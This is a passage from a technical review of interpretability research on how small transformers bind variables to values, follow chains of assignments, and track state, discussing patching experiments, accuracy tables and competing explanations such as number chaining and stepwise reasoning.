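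The same algorithm can also use very different numbers of neurons. Sager and colleagues evened out the size of the learning signal that each neuron received, which increased the effective number of first-layer neurons in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256. The networks still added by combining waves, and test accuracy fell only from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. A list of the neurons involved in one trained network is therefore a poor guide to which neurons another uses.

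Analysts can easily miss even a known algorithm if they put the numbers in the wrong order. In networks that multiply modulo a prime, earlier studies had found waves at every frequency and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reorders the numbers by their discrete logarithms, the exponents that give each number as a power of a fixed base, and a few frequencies stand out. The network multiplies by adding these exponents. Modulo 23, for instance, 2 is 5² and 10 is 5³, so their product is 5⁵, or 20.

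In a chain task, to change b from 18 to 10 by patching, a researcher must change its position on every circle the network uses. If only one circle changed, the others would still contribute to the old answer. The network also has to bring b to where it does the addition. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer in which attention fetches variables' values and passes them to an MLP, which adds them using the same kind of waves.

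## How a variable is linked to its value

To compute c=4+b, a network has to bring the value of b to the place where it does the addition. The equation contains only the letter b, not its value, and the prompt may give values to several other letters. Small transformers learn to find the right value with two attention layers.

### Matching names

In an assignment such as b=17, the name comes before the number. In the first layer, an attention head at the 17 attends to the b and copies the name into the residual stream, so that this position holds both the number and its name. In a later layer, a head at a position where the value of b is needed compares the name there with the names stored at earlier positions, and copies the number from the position that matches. A single layer cannot do this, because the position of the 17 has no link to b until the first head has copied the name there.

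The comparison happens in the attention weights. For a head at position *i*, the weight on position *j* is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ assigns a score to every pair of residual-stream vectors. To match names, it must assign a high score when both vectors contain the same name and a low score otherwise. Softmax amplifies the difference, so if the matching assignment scores 5 and two others score 0, the match receives 98.7 per cent of the attention.

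This lookup is a variant of the induction head, a two-layer circuit that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) analysed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. When a prompt contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head predicts B. A variable lookup finds B in the same way but passes it to a calculation.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two steps in a model trained on Python code with most of its weights held at zero. A head in layer 4 copied the variable name "current" to the token for its starting value, which was either an empty set or an empty string. A head in layer 6 then matched the name and fetched the type. The task used only that one variable name, so it doesn't show how well the circuit tells names apart.

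### One prompt through both layers

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, to add modulo 59. Each prompt assigns numbers to some of 12 variables, then gives two operands to add, each of which can be a number or a variable. The residual stream has 128 dimensions, and the only MLP, with 512 neurons, comes after the second attention layer.

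Take the prompt c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19. The researchers leave out the equals signs in the assignments, put the plus sign before the operands and insert blanks at random, so that the network cannot rely on finding an assignment at a fixed place. The prompt then fills 16 positions, numbered from 0. In one possible layout, these are the positions that matter:

| Position | Token | Added by layer 1 | Added by layer 2 |
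|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | the name c | |
| 8 | 17 | the name b | |
| 10 | 42 | the name a | |
| 13 | b | | |
| 14 | 19 | | |
| 15 | = | b and 19 | the values 17 and 19 |

In layer 1, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, while the final equals sign attends to the two operands. In layer 2, the b stored at the equals sign matches the b stored at position 8, and the head copies the 17. It also copies the 19 directly from position 14. The MLP receives both numbers and produces 36. A wrong match would change the answer, since fetching c would give 20 and fetching a would give 2 (61 minus 59).

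The weights show how the first layer finds the right variable. Numbers score highly with variables, as do positions in the assignment part of the prompt, and the scores generally rise towards the right. Among the places where a variable can stand, the one just before the number always scores highest. This relies on the format of the prompts, in which a variable never stands two places before an assigned number. The method might fail if the format allowed one there.

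Addition also simplifies the second layer's computation. The network doesn't have to record which operand came first, because 17+19 and 19+17 are equal. To compute b=3-a, it would have to distinguish the fetched value from the 3, but this experiment does not test that.

### One adder for numbers and variables

The researchers withheld about 30 per cent of the 3,481 possible number pairs from training. If they withheld 1+3, the network never saw c+3 with c=1, or 1+c with c=3. They also barred some variables from one of the two operand positions. The trained network correctly answered 99.4 per cent of problems with withheld pairs and 99.6 per cent of those with variables in withheld positions.

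The test on number pairs may be easier than it looks. The paper counts 1+3 and 3+1 as separate pairs and doesn't list 3+1 among the withheld forms of 1+3, so the network may have trained on the mirror image of many test problems. But if the researchers chose pairs at random, about 30 per cent of the withheld pairs had their mirror image withheld too. Even if all the network's errors were on those pairs, it would have got 98 per cent of them right.

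Several results suggest that the same MLP adds the operands whether they arrive as numbers or as variables. The vector that enters the MLP is almost the same for 3+4 as for b+4 when b is 3, and differs much more between different sums. It also points in nearly the same direction as the sum of the two vectors that layer 2 would copy from the plain numbers. Linear probes can predict the network's answer after the MLP but not before it. Exoo and colleagues also removed the lookup and fed the MLP the copied vectors for every pair of numbers. This isolated module was right 99.94 per cent of the time, missing only two pairs.

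The isolated test is the most convincing because it shows that the MLP can add correctly without the lookup. An interchange intervention would test the connection between the lookup and the MLP more directly. Replacing the fetched 17 with an 18 from another prompt should change the answer from 36 to 37.

The analysis of the weights covers only one training run. In a second run, accuracy rose in similar jumps at different times. The paper states that the attention patterns were the same across initialisations, but another run might differ in the details of its circuit.

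### What the network learns first

The network learned to add plain numbers in the first 5,000 steps. Towards the end of this phase, variable names began to appear at the positions of their numbers. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, accuracy on prompts with variables jumped. Before the jump, when one operand was a variable and the other a number, the equals sign attended only to the number. Afterwards it attended to both, and the second layer matched names much more sharply.

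One error, on problems with b as the second operand, lasted until about step 16,000. The equals sign attended too weakly to b in layer 1, so it had no clear name to match in layer 2. The paper is inconsistent about which position was withheld from training for b. Its set-up excludes b as the first operand, but its explanation of the error treats the second position as the withheld one. In the other run, the network had similar trouble when k was the first operand.

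Exoo and colleagues also varied the training data. After 30,000 steps, networks could add unseen pairs of plain numbers only if training had included at least about a quarter of all pairs. To handle two variables, they needed about one two-variable prompt for every five prompts with plain numbers. Longer training might lower these thresholds, because networks can start to generalise late in training on modular addition.

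A theorem in the paper helps explain why the lookup follows the adder. It assumes that the adder already works, that the first layer already copies names, and that the second layer attends mainly to operands that are plain numbers. Any attention that happens to fall on the variable's assigned number then makes the right answer more likely, so training strengthens it. The stored name is what distinguishes that position from other assignments. If $u_v$ is the stored vector for name $v$ and $p_T$ marks the position of the equals sign, one training step adds approximately this term to the matrix that scores positions in the second layer:

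$$\sum_v u_v\,(u_v + p_T)^\top$$

If the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, this term adds 2 to the matching assignment's score and 1 to every other assignment's. The first part of the term matches names, and the second increases attention to all assignments equally. Further training should weaken the second part.

The approximation requires the prompt length and the modulus to be much larger than the number of variables. In the trained network, the prompt has 16 positions and there are 12 variables, so the experiment does not meet the theorem's condition on prompt length.

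Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, suggest why lookups tend to appear late and suddenly. If $L$ is the loss, and one position gives position $j$ the score $s_j$ and the attention weight $A_j$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = A_j\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_j} - \sum_k A_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k}\right)$$

A position that receives almost no attention gets almost no learning signal, however useful its contents are. The signal grows as attention to the position grows. Zhao and Du trained a small transformer on synthetic code. Its attention went mostly to punctuation at first, and its accuracy rose quickly when the relevant variables began to receive more attention than the punctuation.

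### Chains need repeated lookups

If a prompt contains b=8, q=b, z=q, looking up z gives only q, which is another variable. Finding the 8 takes two more lookups, and if each lookup depends on the previous one, it must happen in a later layer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, found this procedure in a three-layer transformer with one head per layer. Each prompt listed pairs of symbols, in which the first symbol leads to the second, and the transformer had to name the symbol two steps from a given one. The first layer joined the members of each pair. In each later layer, the last position found the stored pair that began with its current symbol and retrieved the second symbol. The layers wrote their results to different parts of the residual stream, so a new symbol did not overwrite the previous one. The transformer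 solved all test problems with familiar symbols and more than 82 per cent of those in which one symbol was absent from training.

With this method, a network with L layers can take L-1 steps, and Wang and colleagues set the weights of an eight-layer network by hand so that it takes seven. A transformer can use fewer layers by following several links at once, as in the logarithmic-depth construction in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. The paper reports that trained transformers learned a method close to this construction.

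### Following assignments through a program

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) traces such a chain through a larger network. Each program in the study has 17 lines. The first 16 set a variable equal to a digit or to an earlier variable, and the last asks for the value of one variable. Finding that value takes one to four steps back through the assignments, and the training data contain equal numbers of programs for each number of steps. Other assignments form irrelevant chains, some of which branch off from the relevant one.

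The researchers had to choose the programs carefully because, in early experiments with simpler data, networks could succeed by, for example, picking the variable at the end of the longest chain. The final procedure extends long chains more often, so most programs contain several long chains.

The network has 12 layers, eight heads per layer and 37.8 million parameters. The researchers trained it from random weights on 450,000 programs. Its accuracy rose in three phases:

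| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, almost at random |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | Favours the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | Rises to over 99.9% | Follows the chain of assignments |

The second-phase rule works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Line 1 always contains a digit, since there is no earlier variable to refer to. In this phase the network got over 90 per cent of programs right when the answer was on line 1, and about 65 per cent when it was on line 2.

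Wu and colleagues studied how the final network works by patching activations between pairs of programs that differed only in the digit at the start of the relevant chain. When the answer was not on the first two lines, the digit moved down the chain. In the program with b=8, q=b, z=q, it went from the 8 to the b on the right of q=b, then to the q on the right of z=q, and finally to the last line.

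Patching single heads showed which ones were involved in each step of the chain. Head 5 in layer 6 was the main one for the first step, with a smaller contribution from a head in layer 7. Three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 carried out most of the second and third steps, and three heads in layer 11 moved the digit to the output. The head in layer 8 contributed to both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network represents values in a similar way throughout the chain.

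The researchers also looked for separate directions for digits and names at the right-hand side of each assignment. They reduced the 512 dimensions of the residual stream to 256 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then trained classifiers to read the digit and the name of the variable on the left from as few components as possible. The classifiers selected 10 components for the digit and 26 for the name. Swapping only the digit components had the predicted effect 92.17 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name components 87.08 per cent. This supports the two-step lookup, because the name is present at the position of its value and affects the answer. The components were selected for reading the digit and name, not for their ability to control the answer.

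The network does not seem to keep a full table of variables and values. Linear probes on the line break after each line recovered at most 30.87 per cent of the values assigned so far. But the patching results place the values on the right-hand sides, so the probes may have missed values stored elsewhere than at the line breaks.

Chains of four assignments are harder to explain, because the patching signal disappeared after the second assignment although the network still answered correctly. One possible reason is that the two runs differed only in the digit, so patching could not detect names moving between lines. The network might first link z to b, skipping q, and then fetch the 8 directly. A researcher could test this by changing the name in a middle line and tracing that difference instead.

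The network also did well on chains of up to 13 assignments when the answer was not on the first two lines. It has only 12 layers, so it cannot have used a separate layer for each lookup. It may have followed several links at once, but the test may also have been easy. If these programs still had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 that starts on line 3 or later leaves out only lines 1 and 2 and one other line. A simple rule could then pick the right digit fairly often.

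Neither this network nor the two-layer adder solves a chain task, because this network only copies digits along a chain and the adder adds once without reusing the result. A step-by-step network would have to fetch a, compute 3-a, store the result where a later lookup can match it to b, and then do the same for c.

### The early rule stays in use

The model kept its rule for line 1 even after it learned the general method. When the answer was on line 1 and the chain had two or more assignments, the digit moved straight to the final colon in the first layers, before the heads that follow chains could act. Patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer in over 80 per cent of programs with line-1 answers, and this remained true to the end of training. For answers on line 2, the general method replaced the early rule.

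Wu and colleagues conclude that the general method builds on the early rule and overrides it only when necessary. On this reading, the first digit is the default answer. If the network traces the queried variable to a different digit, the later layers add stronger evidence for that digit.

The rule is unreliable on programs of other lengths. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17, but when it was on a later line, the network stayed accurate across programs of 2 to 25 lines. The network probably finds line 1 partly by its distance from the question, which changes with the length of the program. The general method could in principle have found the answers on line 1 too, but it did not compensate when the rule failed.

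Both methods are almost always right on ordinary test programs, so an average score would not distinguish them. Averaging patching results over all programs would also mix the two methods together. A researcher who suspects an early rule can expose it by changing the format enough that the rule fails.

The three phases appeared in all six training runs the researchers compared. In another run, the researchers withheld 10 per cent of the variable-digit combinations, with little effect on accuracy. But the detailed patching results come from a single network, as they do for the two-layer adder.

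### Binding in pretrained models

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) searched Meta's language model LLaMA-13B for the components that fetch variables in short sums. Out of 1,640 components, they found nine attention heads and one MLP. When they replaced these components' activations with activations from a prompt where the variable had a different value, the first digit of the answer changed as predicted 84 per cent of the time. When they used activations from a prompt with a different operation, the digit stayed the same 82 per cent of the time. The second test matters because a search based on the first alone picked out mostly late MLPs, which probably carry the finished answer. The ten components also worked for multiplication, which the search had not used.

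Other models link items by a tag instead of a name. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Each pair had its own tag, stored as one vector added to the person's representation and a different one added to the country's. Exchanging these vectors between the two countries, but not the two people, cut accuracy from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Exchanging them between the two people as well restored it to at least 97 per cent.

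Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that the models used a mixture of methods to retrieve an item. They often used its place in a list, such as the second pair, but in one model examined closely, this explained only about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle of a list of 20. In the middle of a list, the models relied more on matching names and on a direct pointer to the answer.

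Matching names works only when the value comes after the name, because information in these models cannot flow backwards. In "Tim loves tea", a model can store Tim's name at "tea", but it cannot store "tea" at "Tim" to answer "Who loves tea?" An assignment such as b=17 has the right order. But in a chain task with shuffled premises, the equation for c can come before the one for b, so the lookup has no earlier value to find.

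## A worked case in which premise order decides between stepwise reasoning and number chaining

Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of network on chain tasks with the equations either in order or shuffled. The network learned to work through the steps when the equations were in order. When they were shuffled, it failed on more than half of five-step problems, and the researchers concluded that it was adding up the numbers with their printed signs. The evidence for stepwise reasoning is much stronger than that for number chaining.

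### Accuracy with the equations in order

The network is the 12-layer GPT-2 introduced at the start, trained from random weights on chains of up to five steps. To help with longer chains, Lin and colleagues replaced GPT-2's usual position encoding with rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens.

With the equations in order, accuracy reached 100 per cent on new problems of up to five steps. It was 99 per cent on six-step problems and nearly 90 per cent on seven-step ones, although the training data contained no problems of either length. Number chaining would solve only about 24 per cent of six-step problems and 18 per cent of seven-step ones. Accuracy on seven-step problems varied little with the number of variable subtrahends, so the network must have handled the signs correctly, but a signed sum or an associative scan would also do this.

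### Following one changed number

To tell the exact methods apart, the researchers changed the first number in a problem, for example from a=1+4 to a=6+4, and patched activations from the changed problem into the original. They patched blocks of two layers by two tokens because patching one activation at a time had only a marginal effect.

The patches with large effects were mostly at the ends of equations, and they formed a diagonal. In early layers, the change mattered at the end of the first equation, in somewhat deeper layers at the end of the second, and so on down to the question. Changing the first operator instead of the first number gave a similar diagonal.

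The exact methods would send the change along different routes. These are the routes through a chain of six equations, the length shown in the patching maps:

| Method | Equations the change passes through |
|---|---|
| Step by step | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Associative scan | 1, 2, 6 |
| Signed sum | 1, then directly to the final position |

In a scan, the sixth equation merges with the fifth, then with the pair stored two places back, then with the pair stored four places back, at the second equation. A change in the first equation would therefore skip the third, fourth and fifth on its way to the sixth. The diagonal in the map fits only the step-by-step route. Patching in blocks two tokens wide blurs the map slightly, but each equation is six tokens long, so the blur could not make a jump look like a diagonal.

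### Holding an intermediate result fixed

The diagonal shows where the change travels but not what the network passes on. It might pass on the value of each variable, or it might carry all the original numbers forward and add them at the end. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing the numbers in the first two equations in two ways, one of which left the second result as it was. Their example is a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d:

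| Version | a | d | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: a=4+6, d=a+5 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Same d: a=4+1, d=a+10 | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Different d: a=4+1, d=a+4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

If later steps use only d, patching from the "same d" version should have an effect during the first two equations but not afterward. As predicted, the effect faded between the second and third equations when d stayed at 15, but it remained strong when d changed to 9. A network still carrying the separate numbers forward could have shown an effect in both cases, because each replaced the 6 with a 1.

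Patching cannot distinguish a network that stores d from one that passes on only a running total and a count of sign flips, which together determine d. A linear probe for d could tell the difference, but the researchers did not fit one.

### Limiting how far back the network can look

In another test, the researchers let each token in the trained network attend only to itself and a fixed number of tokens before it. The end of each equation is six tokens after the end of the previous one, so a window must span seven tokens to include both. With a window of six, the network lost all ability to solve five-step problems. Accuracy recovered quickly with slightly larger windows.

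The recovery is more informative than the failure, since many networks would fail if they lost connections they had used throughout training. The largest window tested was ten tokens, less than two equations. A signed sum that collects all the numbers at the end could not work with this window, because the final position could not attend to the early equations. A scan could not work either, because it has to attend two and four equations back. A network that gets everything it needs from the previous equation can still work.

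Patching attention and MLP layers separately gave a less complete picture. Attention mattered most in the middle layers, and MLPs in the early and final ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that attention carries the intermediate results forward, while the MLPs prepare the numbers and strengthen the final answer. It is still unclear where the network does each addition. An MLP does at least part of the addition in the small modular adders that other researchers have analysed, so one might expect MLPs to matter all along the diagonal. Perhaps each addition is spread over several layers, so that replacing one layer changes little.

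The task is also easier than it looks. Every equation is relevant and the order is fixed, so the network can ignore variable names, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. They have good evidence for a sequential circuit, but that circuit depends on the order of the equations and may not involve variable binding.

### Accuracy with the equations shuffled

For the shuffled version, the researchers put each template into the training set in up to five orders. More orders did not necessarily help. In early tests with a larger GPT-2, including every possible order increased the data from 850,000 to 7.6 million problems, but test loss hardly fell before the network began to overfit.

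The resulting network did about equally well whether the test problems listed the equations forwards, backwards or at random:

| Steps | Forwards | Backwards | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The number of variable subtrahends made a much bigger difference. These are the accuracies in forward order, with 100 problems in each group:

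| Variable subtrahends | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | – | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.03 |

Lin and colleagues call this the "Variable as Subtrahend Plight" and attribute it to number chaining, which would also explain why order matters so little. They report a similar drop in accuracy in several large language models.

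### Checking the explanation against the totals

The breakdown can be checked against the overall scores. Each step after the first has a one in four chance of subtracting a variable, so among problems with *n* later steps, the share with *k* variable subtrahends is

$$\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{n-k}$$

For three-step problems, the shares are 9/16, 6/16 and 1/16. Weighting the accuracies by these shares gives

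$$0.5625 \times 1.00 + 0.375 \times 0.83 + 0.0625 \times 0.35 \approx 0.90$$

The same calculation works for four and five steps. Pure number chaining solves the problems with no variable subtrahends, plus a few by luck, which add one to three percentage points to the figures in the last column:

| Steps | Reported, forward order | Weighted from the breakdown | Pure number chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
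| 2 | 1.00 | – | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.23 | – | 0.24 |

The weighted figures agree with the reported ones to within about four points, which is reasonable for groups of 100 problems. Longer chains are therefore harder mainly because they tend to subtract more variables.

But pure number chaining does not fit the results on short problems. A quarter of the two-step problems subtract a variable, and number chaining should fail on nearly all of these, yet the network solved every two-step problem. On three-step problems that subtract one variable, number chaining should be right about 4 per cent of the time, but the network was right 83 per cent of the time. The network's score approaches the score expected from pure number chaining only as the problems get longer, and matches it at six steps.

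A partly learned sign rule might explain this. Suppose a network reverses the signs correctly when the variable subtrahend is in one particular place in the chain, but otherwise adds the numbers. It would get all two-step problems right, because there is only one possible place. With one variable subtrahend, it would score about 0.52 on three-step problems, 0.36 on four-step ones and 0.28 on five-step ones. The actual network scored 0.83, 0.33 and 0.20. So it seems to have handled both places fairly well in three-step problems, but in longer ones only the equivalent of about one place or less.

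The published results can't confirm this, because they don't show accuracy by the position of the subtraction or which wrong answers the network gave. On five-step problems with two or more variable subtrahends, the network scored 3 to 5 per cent, which either number chaining or guessing would score by luck. If the network was chaining numbers, most of its wrong answers should equal the sum of the numbers with their printed signs.

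### The patching evidence for number chaining

Lin and colleagues also looked for number chaining inside a network, but not the one in the tables above, because its accuracy was too low. They used a 24-layer GPT-2 that started from weights pretrained on ordinary text, and studied mainly three-step problems. They changed the first number and compared four forms that a step can take:

| Form of the step | Example | Tokens where patching mattered |
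|---|---|---|
| Variable plus number | b=a+3 | Numbers and the output |
| Number plus variable | b=3+a | Numbers and the output |
| Variable minus number | b=a-3 | Numbers and the output |
| Number minus variable | b=3-a | Numbers, the output and the variable |

The researchers conclude that the network chains the numbers directly unless a step subtracts a variable, in which case it needs the variable's value. Premise order did not change the pattern for the other three forms. Four-step problems also showed a clear difference when a step subtracted a variable.

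These maps are compatible with other methods. In the first three forms, no sign needs reversing, so number chaining and the signed sum are the same calculation. Only the fourth form could distinguish them, and there the network does something that number chaining would not require.

The maps do not rule out stepwise reasoning either. A network could gather the numbers at the final position and work through the steps there, one layer after another. Patching would then show effects only at the numbers and the output, as in the first three rows. Yao, Du and colleagues found an arrangement of this kind in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025). Their networks answered questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", with up to four relations in a row. All the intermediate people were readable at the last token of the question, and patching showed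 that the networks used earlier ones in shallower layers and later ones in deeper layers.

The fixed-result test could detect hidden steps like these. A researcher would patch the final position, layer by layer, from a problem with different numbers but the same value of b. If the network computed b there, the patch should stop having an effect beyond some layer. Lin and colleagues ran this test only on the network trained with ordered equations.

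### More data and other starting weights

The appendices to the paper describe further networks trained on shuffled equations, and most of them do not behave like number chainers. These are their accuracies on five-step problems in forward order:

| Network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 variable subtrahends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, random starting weights | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
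| 24 layers, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| The same, 50,000 templates per length | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| The same, 500,000 five-step templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Number chaining predicts a score of about 0.04 whenever at least one subtrahend is a variable, but the pretrained 24-layer network used for the patching maps scored 0.97 with three variable subtrahends. A purely stepwise method does not explain the network's scores either, because its score collapses with four, and a network that can subtract a variable in three steps should be able to do so in a fourth.

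Premise order also mattered in these networks. With three variable subtrahends, the pretrained 24-layer network's accuracy fell from 0.97 in forward order to 0.06 in reverse, so it cannot have been using a rule that ignores order. With four variable subtrahends, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, instead rose from 0.40 in forward order to 0.61 in random order and 0.69 in reverse.

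A signed sum might work better in reverse order, because the network has then read every equation that affects a number's sign by the time it reaches that number. Stepwise reasoning has no such advantage, because it cannot compute any value until it reaches the last equation. Qwen's scores therefore fit a partly learned signed sum better than stepwise reasoning. This is only a conjecture, since nobody has looked for the running totals inside the model.

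### A lasting flaw or unfinished learning

Lin and colleagues interpret these results as a lasting failure to track variables and compute step by step, and write that "data scaling does not address the core reasoning flaw". Accuracy on the hardest problems was still below 50% with 500,000 five-step templates. Adding layers did not help networks trained from random weights, and pretrained GPT-2 models larger than the 24-layer one did no better than it did.

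Their data also support a more optimistic reading, that the limit is not fixed. Accuracy on those problems rose from 0.05 to 0.25 and then to 0.47 as the training set grew, with similar gains in the other two orders. A 24-layer network failed when trained from random weights, but when it started from pretrained weights it solved nearly all five-step problems with up to three variable subtrahends in forward order. The architecture can therefore represent a much better method than the one it learned from scratch.

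Sparse training data can't be the whole explanation for the network's errors. A five-step problem has 512 possible combinations of operators and variable positions, and its equations can appear in 120 orders, which makes 61,440 arrangements. The training set had 25,000 templates in five orders each, or about two templates per arrangement. But four-step problems had about 41 templates per arrangement, and the network still got only 57 per cent of them right in forward order. With ordered equations, about 49 templates per arrangement were enough for 100 per cent accuracy on five-step problems.

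The hardest problems were rare in training, which suggests that the networks that failed on them had not learned to work step by step. Only one five-step template in 256 subtracts a variable in every later step, or about 98 of the 25,000. A stepwise network would not need to see that combination, because it could reuse what it had learned about each step, as the network trained on ordered equations seems to have done. A network that learns which signs to reverse for each combination needs examples of all of them. Rarity does not fully explain the failure, however, because accuracy on these problems was still 0.47 with the largest training set, which contained nearly 2,000 such templates.

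No one appears to have directly replicated the shuffled experiment or published a reply to it. Several other studies are relevant to choosing between the two readings.

Yao and colleagues show that accuracy can stay low as training data increase and then rise abruptly. Their networks learned facts about 500 invented people and then answered questions that combined several facts. With 20,000 training questions, accuracy was 99.9 per cent on questions with two relations. On questions with four relations, it was 4.0 per cent with 20 times as many training questions, 6.3 per cent with 50 times as many and 100 per cent with 100 times as many. Training in stages, from short questions to long ones, reduced the number needed from 100 times as many to five times as many. Mixing the lengths, as Lin and colleagues did, helped only modestly. These results suggest that a tenfold increase in templates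 is too small to establish that a flaw is lasting. The comparison is loose, though, because these questions always listed the relations in a fixed order and involved no arithmetic.

A network may also have to learn the same operation separately for each place in a chain. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 on questions that combine two facts, but never used certain facts as the second. The network failed on every kind of test question that needed one of those facts in second place, although it could use the same facts in first place. If subtraction works similarly, a network that handles 3-a in the second step will not automatically handle 3-c in the fourth. This would also produce a partly learned sign rule.

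Lack of depth is a less likely explanation. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) describes a three-layer transformer trained on chains of four links. Three layers are too few to follow such a chain one link at a time, and the model's accuracy stayed at 35 to 40 per cent because it succeeded only when the links came in a suitable order. The 12-layer network in the shuffled experiment had enough layers for five steps, and its accuracy hardly depended on order.

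The training signal may matter more. The networks trained on chain tasks received only the final answer, not the correct intermediate values. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also used arithmetic modulo 23, but its training problems branched and had up to 32 variables. A problem counted as solved only if every variable was right. Networks trained just to output the values failed on all but small problems. The researchers then applied the same layers repeatedly and, after each pass, trained the network on the values it should have computed by then. They also converted its internal state to discrete symbols between passes and trained it to correct errors. This network was nearly perfect on problems with up to 128 variables.

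That experiment changed several things at once, and its example prompt lists the equations in an order that allows each value to be computed in turn. It therefore shows that a transformer can learn a general stepwise method for this arithmetic, but not that it can do so when the equations are shuffled. *Inside the Loop*, a 2026 study of transformers that reuse their layers, studies shuffled order with a task that requires following links around a cycle. It starts from the idea that reusing layers should favour a repeated step, although it is unclear whether such models actually run a step-by-step algorithm.

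The most direct test of whether the failure is a lasting flaw or unfinished learning would be to keep the 12-layer network and the shuffled equations, but train in stages or add the intermediate values as targets. If accuracy then no longer depended on the number of variable subtrahends, the original failure would have come from the training, not the network. Adding irrelevant equations to the training problems would also discourage number chaining.

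## Parallel circuits for chains of operations

Lin and colleagues' networks either worked through a chain in order or relied on rules that failed on many problems. Other networks solve long chains correctly without following the order of the steps. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found circuits that do this in transformers that track 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, many more steps than the transformers have layers.

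### Rearrangements as arithmetic

Each input is a permutation, a reordering of the objects. After each one, the network has to output the combined effect of all the permutations so far, which Li and colleagues call the state. There are six possible states for three objects and 120 for five.

With three objects, the problem has the same structure as addition and sign changes modulo 3. If the places are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the operation x+1 moves every object one place along, and 0-x leaves place 0 alone and swaps the other two. The six operations x, x+1, x+2, 0-x, 1-x and 2-x match the six permutations one to one, so combining permutations is the same as merging the equations of a chain task.

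A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps. Here the odd permutations are the three subtractions, so the parity of a state depends on whether the chain so far has subtracted a variable an odd or even number of times. The signed sum uses the same flip count. A fixed number of layers can solve the three-object problem by tracking this parity and a count modulo 3. If the usual conjecture about circuits holds, no fixed number of layers can solve the five-object problem for sequences of every length.

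As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, training supplies the correct state at every position, not just the final answer.

### Eight steps in three layers

Take the eight operations x+1, 2-x, x+2, 0-x, x+1, 1-x, 2-x and x+2, applied in that order modulo 3. Under an associative scan, the final position draws on these merged operations:

| After layer | Position 2 | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 8 |
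|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-x (steps 1–2) | 1-x (steps 3–4) | 0-x (steps 5–6) | 1-x (steps 7–8) |
| 2 | – | x (steps 1–4) | – | x+1 (steps 5–8) |
| 3 | – | – | – | x+1 (steps 1–8) |

A network that works step by step takes seven layers, because the first operation is already the first state and each later one needs a layer. The two methods need different positions along the way:

| After layer | Step by step | Associative scan |
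|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 |
| 1 | 2 to 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 3 to 8 | 4, 8 |
| 3 | 4 to 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 |

Li and colleagues detect this difference with prefix patching. They change only the first permutation, run the network on the changed sequence, and restore the original activations at one layer for every position up to some position *t*. In both columns, the earliest position listed is the one that contains the effect of the first step, so restoring a prefix brings back the original answer only if the prefix reaches that position. The shortest prefix that works grows by one position per layer under the step-by-step method (1, 2, 3, 4) and doubles with each layer under a scan (1, 2, 4, 8).

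A constant-depth method gathers information from the whole sequence at the final position within a few layers, regardless of sequence length. After those layers, prefixes that end before the final position have no effect.

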